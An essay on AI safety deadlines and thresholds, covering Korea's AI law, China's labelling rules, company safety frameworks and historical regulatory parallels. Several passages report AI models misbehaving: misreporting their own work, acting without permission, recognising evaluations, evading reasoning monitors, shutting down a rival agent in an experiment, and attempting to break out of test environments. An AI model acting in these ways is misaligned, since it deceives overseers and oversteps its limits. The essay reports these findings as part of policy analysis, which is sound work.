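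The only survey of readiness covered 101 Korean AI startups. Startup Alliance, an organisation that supports startups, found that 98% of them had no system in place to comply and nearly half were unfamiliar with the details of the law. Lee dates the survey to December 2025, after the ministry had announced that it would suspend fines. The startups may have been unprepared because the decree was late or because they knew they wouldn't be fined, but the survey doesn't show which. It also didn't cover large companies, which have legal departments.

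### Few companies had much to do on the first day

The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* describes three groups of duties, covering "high-impact" AI, "high-performance" AI and the labelling of AI-generated content. The government considered that the first two groups applied to almost nobody in January 2026.

The safety duties for high-performance AI require developers to identify, assess and reduce risks and to monitor their systems. They begin at 10^26 computing operations, the figure that California also uses. The Korean decree counts operations across all of a system's training, so two stages of 6 × 10^25 each would exceed the threshold. (Lee mistakenly describes the figure as a speed per second.) The system must also use the most advanced technology and pose a serious risk to fundamental rights, as Yoon (2026) explains in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'*. The government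 believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met all the criteria.

ITIF, an American technology think tank, objects in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) that computing power doesn't reliably predict risk. It wanted Korea's AI Safety Institute to test deployed models instead. Computing power has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts, while a test of a deployed model comes after the public is using it. But the two extra conditions don't answer ITIF's objection. A system has to meet all three conditions, so the extra two can exempt a large model that is harmless but can't cover a smaller one that is dangerous.

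High-impact AI covers listed areas such as health care, hiring, loans and criminal investigation. The Korea Herald reports that the government counts only fully automated systems as high-impact and knew of no Korean service that qualified, although self-driving cars might qualify later. A program that ranks job applicants for a human manager would therefore probably not be subject to the Korean duties, while the EU would treat it as high-risk.

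Labelling was the duty that affected most firms. Companies must clearly disclose realistic fakes, such as an invented video of a real person. For other content, they may use invisible marks in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the image or sound.

### What the suspension covers

Yoo (2026) reports in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* that the grace period covers investigations as well as fines. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, says the ministry may still act in exceptional cases.

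For a large company, the pause in investigations probably matters more than the pause in fines. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. According to the Korea Herald, the ministry fines a company only for ignoring an order to correct a violation, though Cooley (2026) also lists refusing an inspection and failing to appoint a representative in Korea. A company like Google could easily pay the fine, but an order to change or suspend a service would cost it much more, and the ministry is unlikely to issue one without investigating first.

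Critics think the grace period leaves very little of the law. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The article calls the grace period multi-year, but the ministry has promised only "at least one year".

The objection that firms will ignore a date without fines is stronger than it first appears from the model of a firm's choice. If suspending fines makes it cheaper to be caught unprepared than to prepare early, a firm is better off waiting even if it is certain the date will hold. It will then prepare only if it has other reasons, such as customers who insist on compliance.

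By late September 2026, Korean firms had sent the ministry's support desk 461 online questions about the Act, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (Jo, 2026). Of these, 212 were about transparency and 117 about whether a system was high-impact. Some firms were therefore trying to comply, but firms that write to a help desk are likely to be the more conscientious ones. Nobody appears to have counted how many Korean services label their output.

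The questions also show that much was still unsettled eight months after the duties began. Under the ministry's guidelines, a company that marks its images invisibly must also tell the user at least once, in words or sound, that AI made them. Some firms complain that this removes the point of an invisible mark. A bill in committee would divide the labelling duty between a model's developer and the companies that build services on it. A small company that uses someone else's model has a reason to wait, because part of its duty may soon pass to the developer.

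Firms can ask the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, which takes up to 30 days and can take 30 more. Only a little over ten had asked by mid-September, according to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과* (2026). This is consistent with the government's view that few systems qualify, but firms may also see little to gain from asking when the answer could give them new duties.

### Whether the fines will start in January 2027

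The ministry could end the grace period on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. It had said from the start that it might extend the period, depending on international standards and market conditions. By early December 2026 it appeared to have announced neither an extension nor a start date for fines. The presidential AI strategy committee adopted a framework for future AI laws on 6 November, but OhmyNews' *쏟아지는 AI 입법에... 정부, 일관된 '입법 틀' 마련*, which covers the framework, doesn't mention the fines.

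The ministry is rewriting its guidelines on high-impact AI. Officials told Seoul Shinmun that they were aiming for January 2027 and would publish by the middle of the year at the latest. If the guidelines slip to June and the fines start in January, the ministry could penalise companies under criteria it is about to replace. Companies would then have a good argument for an extension. The unfinished European standards could give them another, since the ministry named international standards as a consideration.

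The ministry can apparently extend the suspension of fines without asking the National Assembly, whereas postponing the duties would have required a new statute. This makes the end of the grace period less credible than the original date. Lee argues that Korea should instead phase in penalties on a timetable and raise the maximum penalty.

Supporters think Korea was right to spend the first year giving guidance before enforcing the law. Frederico Costa, who leads AI policy in the Asia-Pacific region for Amazon Web Services, praised this approach (Shim (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*). Amazon has an obvious interest in mild enforcement, but the argument has some merit. The support desk collected hundreds of real questions, and the ministry is using reported cases of harm to revise its guidelines. Postponing the law itself would have produced fewer questions and reports, because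 companies ask more precise questions about a duty they already have.

### China finished the standard before it announced the date

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued China's labelling rules with three other government bodies. It published a draft of the rules for comment in September 2024, and the national committee on cybersecurity standards released a draft of the technical standard at the same time. The committee had already issued a voluntary guide to labelling in August 2023. The government issued the final standard, GB 45438-2025, on 28 February 2025.

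Two weeks later, on 14 March, the regulator published the final rules with their start date. Companies had both texts five and a half months before the rules took effect. The standard is mandatory, unlike a European harmonised standard.

The rules require one kind of label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a study of standards for identifying AI agents, the metadata must contain a code for the provider, an identifier for the content and the time of generation. The standard also sets formats for text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes.

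Suppose someone makes a video with an AI tool and posts it on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The tool's provider must add both labels to the video, and Douyin must then check the metadata.

1. If the metadata identifies the video as AI-generated, Douyin labels it as such.
2. If the metadata has no such mark but the user declares that AI made the video, Douyin labels it as possibly AI-generated.
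3. If neither is the case but Douyin detects signs of AI, it labels the video as suspected.

The rules also impose duties on app stores, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that they forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter or hide a label. As an exception, a provider may supply a file without the visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must keep a record for at least six months.

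The 2025 rules mostly made an existing labelling duty more exact and extended it to more companies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces labelling duties to rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-made images, voices and video) that took effect on 10 January 2023.

### What outsiders can and can't see in China

Around 1 September 2025, several of the largest platforms, including WeChat, Douyin, Weibo and Xiaohongshu, announced labelling features or new rules for users. The announcements are decent evidence that big companies took the date seriously, but they don't show how much AI content the platforms labelled or what smaller services did.

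Independent measurements of compliance are scarce everywhere. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of platforms under EU law, found little systematic evidence of how any platform applies AI labels in practice, and noted that platforms disclose little. The problem is worse in China, because the government controls most of the information about enforcement. The regulator announces enforcement campaigns and reports totals of removed posts and punished accounts, but a large total could mean either strict enforcement or widespread violations. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from these totals without knowing how much unlabelled AI content exists.

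China publishes a register of algorithms, which had 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in November 2025, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026). The register lists services that have filed with the state, but a filing is not evidence that a service labels its output a year later.

Outside researchers could test some of this by uploading files with correct metadata to each platform and counting how many are labeled, then repeating the test with the metadata removed. They would need accounts, which normally require verified identity. The test would measure the platforms' part of the system fairly well, but researchers still wouldn't know what share of all AI content carries a label, how often officials settle violations privately, or whether companies comply because they fear penalties or for some other reason.

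China's deadline held in the sense that the rules took effect on the announced day and major platforms visibly responded. How far companies comply is unknown.

### Why Europe could not simply copy the Chinese order

China's regulator could set the date after the standard existed because the state controlled both. It invited comments but, unlike the European standards bodies, didn't need a consensus among companies and national institutes. Registration gives the state further leverage, because a separate national standard on the safety of generative AI now serves as the practical benchmark for registering large models. Providers therefore have a strong reason to follow that standard, whatever its formal status.

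*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the Chinese duties serve the state's control of content and leave individuals with little recourse. The labelling metadata may also help the state control content, since a provider code and a content identifier make it easier to trace a post to the service that produced it.

A standard that the state settles quickly may also be narrow. GB 45438-2025 can require three fields in a file and let anyone check that they are there, which is far simpler than defining an acceptable level of bias in hiring software. Even within its subject, it doesn't cover screenshots of AI-generated images, which carry none of the original metadata, so the platform has to rely on the user's honesty or its own detection. Five and a half months gave companies time to add the labels, but no public trial shows how many labels survive copying and editing.

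China's rule is more fairly compared with the EU's marking rules for AI-generated content, which also began mostly on schedule, with a voluntary code and no harmonised standard. China's experience is therefore weak evidence that the EU would have met its high-risk deadline if it had finished the standards first. The ten subjects in the EU's standards request might also have taken a Chinese committee years.

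China has also avoided setting some difficult deadlines. The State Council, China's cabinet, first planned a general AI law in 2023, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* records that China has yet to enact one. China's safety framework, revised in September 2025, names AI agents among the risks to be governed, but a year later no binding rules for agents had followed, so there was no compliance deadline to meet.

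## Pledges outside the law: calendar dates and capability thresholds

AI companies have also made safety promises that no law required. Some set a calendar date, as a statute does. Others take effect when tests suggest a model can do something dangerous, so nobody knows the date in advance. A company that breaks such a promise mainly risks its reputation, although California can now fine large developers for violating the frameworks they publish.

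### Two calendar dates with no law behind them

In May 2024, Britain and South Korea hosted an AI summit at which 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* names Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company promised to publish a framework explaining what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. If it couldn't keep a model below that level, it would not develop or release it. The details were due before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

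This was a political date that followed the summit calendar, and there is no sign that anyone first estimated how long a framework takes to write. Four more companies signed later. The last update to the UK government's official page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), added signatories three days before the deadline.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks what the signatories published. The table combines its lists from March and December 2025.

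| Signatories | Result |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Framework published by March 2025 |
| Nvidia | Framework published by December 2025, if not earlier |
| IBM, Samsung | Something narrower |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | No framework by December 2025 |

At least 11 of the 20 signatories therefore met the deadline or missed it by a few weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI deserve less credit than the others because they had written their frameworks in 2023. On the two partial cases, METR notes that IBM only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung's framework covers on-device AI.

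At most one more signatory published a framework between March and December 2025, after the deadline had passed. In the EU, by contrast, developers kept publishing training summaries for months after fines became possible. A summit gives companies a reason to publish by a particular day, but companies that miss that day have little reason to catch up.

Publishing a document was also the easier part of the promise. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the original 16 companies had not done everything they agreed to. Its examples include Meta and xAI, which had published frameworks, and Mistral, which had not.

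The second date is the end of 2026. On 22 September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by then on limits that no AI developer or user may cross, with robust enforcement. By early December 2026, governments appeared to have reached no such agreement.

The companies in Seoul set a deadline for themselves, whereas the red lines call set one of 31 December 2026 for governments that had promised nothing, so no government will break a promise by missing it. The call's argument was that time for effective action was running out. That is a judgement about risk, and no measurement points to that date in particular.

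### How a threshold starts a duty

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky argued for a different kind of promise, in which a developer commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain ability, and to delaying the model if they aren't ready. One of his examples is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would first have to make sure that ordinary users couldn't easily get that help.

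Capability thresholds are attractive because people who disagree about the future can accept the same rule. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help a novice build a weapon gives up nothing by promising safeguards in case it does. Thresholds also don't require anyone to forecast a date. EU legislators had to guess in 2024 how long firms and standards bodies would need, whereas a threshold should start the duty when the danger appears.

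A typical framework works in four steps:

1. The company names an ability that would make a model much more dangerous.
2. It describes the safeguards that such a model needs.
3. It tests each new model for the ability.
4. If the model has the ability, or the tests can't rule it out, the company must have the safeguards in place before it releases the model or, for the worst risks, before it develops the model further.

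The words "can't rule it out" mean that unclear evidence is enough to start the duties under a company framework of this type. The readiness trigger that the Commission proposed for high-risk AI would instead have postponed the duties until the long-stop date if the evidence was unclear.

Anthropic's experience in May 2025 illustrates the rule. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Before May 2025, the company had released all its models under ASL-2, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and protecting their weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 requires defences against sophisticated attackers, though not against states.

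When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold for ASL-3. Anthropic says it had ruled this out for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but had expected that a later model might need ASL-3 protections and had started building them. It applied them to Opus 4 as a precaution and kept the right to remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

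To prevent misuse, the new safeguards used separate AI classifiers to read what users ask and what the model answers, and to block a narrow class of weapons-related material. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers. The aim was to stop long, step-by-step assistance, not to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

To prevent theft, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave its systems. Because a model's weights are so large, this makes copying them slow, which gives the company more time to notice and stop a thief.

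### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

The same policy implied that Anthropic would stop developing a model if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. On 24 February 2026 the company dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund compare the old and new policies in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
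| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic would pause | No promise to pause |
| ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required |
| Security against theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A written case that Anthropic had reduced the risk to an acceptable level | Anthropic pursues its published safety goals |
| Reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months |

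Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. The first was that its test results had become ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

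Anthropic also wrote that US politics had turned against regulation and that no company could meet the most demanding safeguards alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

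Williams and Freund also report the argument that a strict rule can make companies less honest when they measure their own models. If crossing a threshold leads to a costly pause, a company has a reason not to find that it has crossed it.

This closely resembles the problem Kydland and Prescott described. In 2023 a pause was a distant possibility and easy to promise. By 2026 Anthropic might have lost its market position by pausing, so keeping the promise was no longer the best choice, even though making it had been. A board member wrote of no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast", but the purpose of a commitment is to prevent a later change of mind. Competition made the problem worse, because a pause by one company might only have given the lead to a less careful one.

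Since its second version, however, the policy had let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Both clauses are hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, in which companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their own limits.

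Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. He called the new document a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since the company can change it at any time. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, but came to see the change as the best of three poor options. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, used its escape clause and argued that its model added little to the danger, or honestly admitted that it wouldn't pause, as it did. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the extra reporting.

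Their argument is persuasive about what Anthropic should have done in 2026, given that it wasn't willing to pause. It is less reassuring about thresholds. Anthropic carried out the safeguards it could manage and removed its most demanding promise before any model had tested it. If a developer can do that, a threshold is credible only to the extent that the developer will accept the sacrifices it requires when the time comes.

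### Two delays at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability levels. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

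On 7 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model to receive that label.

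The testing shows how much judgement is involved. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for writing attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of an operating system. One browser and one operating system are not "many" systems, so OpenAI seems to have applied its definition cautiously.

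The company then had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough. In a test of attempts to get around its safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran tests, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

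The threshold therefore caused a short delay. OpenAI had separately paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and held back certain larger runs until late August. That pause followed an accident, so it is not evidence that the threshold worked.

OpenAI's second delay was over how a model behaved, not how capable it was. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's story, reports that on 28 September the company abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was less honest than the previous version about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with a task without asking permission. It also sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe.

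This was an ordinary readiness test, in that the product had to pass before it could go on sale. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, told AP that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether the company would apply the same standard again.

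The decision is still fairly good evidence that an internal test can stop a launch. It came the day before OpenAI's conference for software developers, where the company had often presented new products. But OpenAI was also under unusual pressure after a summer of accidents, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the following day. A company might apply its standards less strictly when it is under less pressure.

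### How well can anyone measure the risk?

A threshold can replace a calendar date only if tests can show, at roughly the right time, that a model has crossed it. Such tests can be imprecise. METR's well-known measure estimates how long a programming task a model can complete, based on the time a human programmer would need. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. The range was so wide because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

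Suppose a law imposed a duty on any model that could complete 24-hour tasks. Opus 4.6 would be exempt if the law used the best estimate, but covered if the law applied whenever a developer couldn't rule out 24 hours, so coverage would depend more on the choice of rule than on the test.

The error can also be expressed in months of progress. METR's estimate rose from 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every three months. Going from 5 to 66 hours takes log₂(66/5), or about 3.7, doublings, which is roughly 11 months at that pace. A duty that relied on this measure could begin many months early or late, which is comparable to the 16 months by which the EU postponed its rules for listed uses.

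Results also depend on the testers' choices. Most tests limit how much computing a model may use on a task. *More compute, more capability*, a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that raising the limit changes how capable a model appears and how fast the field seems to be moving. An attacker with a large budget might therefore get more out of a model than its developer did in testing.

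The most awkward problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. This biases results towards making the model look safer than it is, so a duty that depends on the test would tend to start late or not at all.

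METR reached a similar conclusion about a whole risk assessment. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models acting against people's intentions) from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* describes some of the evidence, including a controlled experiment in which Claude Mythos 5 shut down a competing AI agent.

In October, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. Limited capability is reassuring in 2026 but will become less so with each stronger model.

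This uncertainty affects a disputed AI research threshold in Anthropic's policy, which is a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. METR studied the company's internal work and estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

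The lower end of the range would put Anthropic well below the threshold and the upper end well above it. METR also compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, not with the years named in the policy. But whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold makes little practical difference, because it has promised only to pursue its published safety goals once it does, and those goals aren't binding.

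### Computing power as a trigger

Several governments avoid these difficulties by basing their thresholds on the number of computing operations, which a model can't change by behaving differently in a test. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea all use 10^26 operations, and the EU uses 10^25 for its strictest rules on models.

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed a serious weakness in this approach. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

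These models fall below the legal threshold even when later stages of training are counted. California and South Korea both count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a developer improves a model by rewarding good results. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the company's figure also includes the later stages.

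Anthropic is probably still subject to California's law. One model trained with more than 10^26 operations is enough to make a company a frontier developer, and a commenter on the same post pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well exceed that threshold. But the law uses the same threshold to define a *frontier model*, so duties that apply to a particular model, such as publishing a transparency report on release, don't cover one trained with less compute, however capable it is. A developer efficient enough to keep every model below the threshold would have no duties under the law.

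The EU is in a better position because its strictest model rules would cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which California would exempt. The AI Act also lets the Commission add models trained with less compute, based on their capabilities. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* from IT之家, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which makes the recommendation more believable.

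Lowering the compute threshold would help only temporarily, since developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. The count of operations is also less objective than it sounds, because it usually comes from the developer. The leading companies keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, and outside estimates for Claude were typically too high.

OpenAI has proposed another early signal. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki recommends measuring how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words), the measure is the average

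L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower L means better prediction. OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, where strong abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level of measured risk that none will pass until their methods for monitoring AI reach a specific milestone. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named no first limit and no date. Microsoft's head of AI objected that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable.

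Kaplan replied that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing L. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of four OpenAI models on a capability index where higher is better.

| Model | L | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that companies would respond to such a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to seek high scores by undesirable means. He would combine several measures, including tests of finished models and of their ability to evade monitoring. This combination would be harder to game, but it would bring back the problems of ambiguous results and models that recognise tests.

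### When a company measures itself

The strongest evidence for capability thresholds is that companies have acted on them. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better classifiers, and OpenAI's policy delayed a valuable product by several weeks. The idea has also spread from company policies into law. California, New York and the EU now require developers to have frameworks for managing severe risks.

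The main objection to capability thresholds is that the company bound by a threshold usually writes it, runs the tests and decides what the results mean. The company can also rewrite the rule. Anthropic revised its policy eight days before it activated ASL-3, and its list of current and prior versions includes four versions dated between late February and late May 2026. In August, OpenAI described its original 2023 framework as obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

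Frequent changes can be reasonable. A rule written when AI models were little more than chatbots was bound to need revision, and OpenAI's August changes added requirements. But a company can revise a threshold as easily to avoid a burden as to correct a mistake, and Zhu's study of framework revisions found that companies were less open about changes that weakened their promises.

A promised delay can be impossible to check even when its length is precise. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date or would see the new one. It adds that Anthropic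 decides which work is exempt as safety research.

That is a fair criticism of the evidence, but it doesn't show that the delay was invented. The blog accepts that there was probably some delay, because Anthropic mentioned one of more than a month in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei has also defended the company's record by pointing to costly decisions such as holding back its Mythos model.

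Outside reviewers could solve part of the problem. Kaplan suggests placing external auditors inside the companies, and METR has seen evidence at Anthropic that the public hasn't. But METR relies on what the company agrees to share, and Anthropic redacted parts of METR's study of AI research. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's view that broader reviews aren't yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do them. They reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by promising to work with them. For now, Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the model meets a very high capability standard and the company considers the public version heavily redacted. Anthropic therefore largely decides whether a review happens.

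## Car exhaust, train control and the ozone layer: three completed histories

Most AI deadlines are too recent to judge, but three older sets of safety deadlines have already passed. In 1970 the United States told carmakers to cut exhaust pollution by about 90% within five or six years. In 2008 it told railways to install a system that stops trains automatically by the end of 2015. In 1987 governments agreed on dates for cutting the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The car and rail dates slipped by years, though the industries eventually installed the technology. Governments brought the main ozone dates forward.

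### A 90% cut by 1975

Before 1970, US officials could require only pollution controls that were already feasible. Progress was slow, and in 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay such controls. On 31 December 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require that new cars, from the 1975 model year, emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than 1970 models. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later.

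Congress based the size of the cuts on health and deliberately required more than existing technology could achieve, according to *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004). There is less evidence that it chose the year by estimating when carmakers would be ready. Ford said it needed 44 to 60 months to make a significant design change, and Congress passed the law about 44 months before the 1975 models went on sale.

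Congress did provide a way out. The head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the 1975 limits for one year, but only after finding that:

1. the suspension was essential to the public interest;
2. the company had made every effort in good faith to comply;
3. the company had shown that the necessary technology wasn't available in time;
4. a study by the National Academy of Sciences, and any other information the agency had, did not indicate otherwise.

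So the duty would begin on time unless an official found the industry wasn't ready. The European Commission's proposed trigger for high-risk AI instead required a finding of readiness before the duties could start early.

### How the first date slipped

Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors applied for a suspension in the spring of 1972. The EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused in May. According to the D.C. Circuit's ruling on his decision, *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the agency had data on about 500 test cars. Only one had met the limits, and none had been driven 50,000 miles, the distance over which a car had to keep meeting them.

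The EPA therefore had to predict how the cars would perform, using a simple formula:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor.

To predict hydrocarbon emissions from Ford's cars at 50,000 miles, the EPA multiplied their emissions at 4,000 miles by about 0.8, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences had used a factor of 2.5. For a car that emitted 0.30 grams per mile at 4,000 miles, the EPA's factor gives 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles, below the limit of 0.41, while the Academy's gives 0.75, above it. The EPA never explained why it expected no deterioration.

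In February 1973 the court sent the decision back to the EPA after comparing the harm from two possible mistakes. If the EPA granted a suspension that carmakers didn't need, the air would be somewhat dirtier for a year, but the Academy thought the effect would be small because 1974 models were already much cleaner than older cars. If the EPA refused a suspension that they did need, the companies might be unable to sell their cars. About one American job in seven depended on car production, and the judges thought the government would never shut the industry down, which is the time inconsistency problem that Kydland and Prescott described in a paper four years later.

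An EPA official had argued that refusing to suspend the limits was safer. If the technology failed, the agency could relax them later, but it probably couldn't restore them after suspending them. The court replied that late relief would hurt whichever company had prepared best. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and pollution controls made cars less pleasant to drive. If General Motors failed in 1974 and the EPA relaxed the limits, Ford would already have equipped its factories to build cleaner cars that fewer people wanted.

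This adds a cost that the earlier example of a firm's choice left out. In that example, preparing costs 10 whether or not the date holds. If a prepared firm also loses 5 to its competitors when the date slips, preparing is worthwhile only if the date is at least about 32% likely to hold, up from 12%.

The court also argued that a limited "safety valve" would make the final date firmer. A one-year suspension would deal with real hardship, and the government could then insist on the full cuts in 1976. The argument is reasonable, but Congress later postponed the 1976 date as well.

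Ruckelshaus granted the suspension on 11 April 1973 and set temporary limits for 1975. The table comes from his decision, reprinted in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973).

| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| 1974 federal limit | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
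| 1975 temporary limit, most of the country | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1975 temporary limit, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original 1975 limit | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

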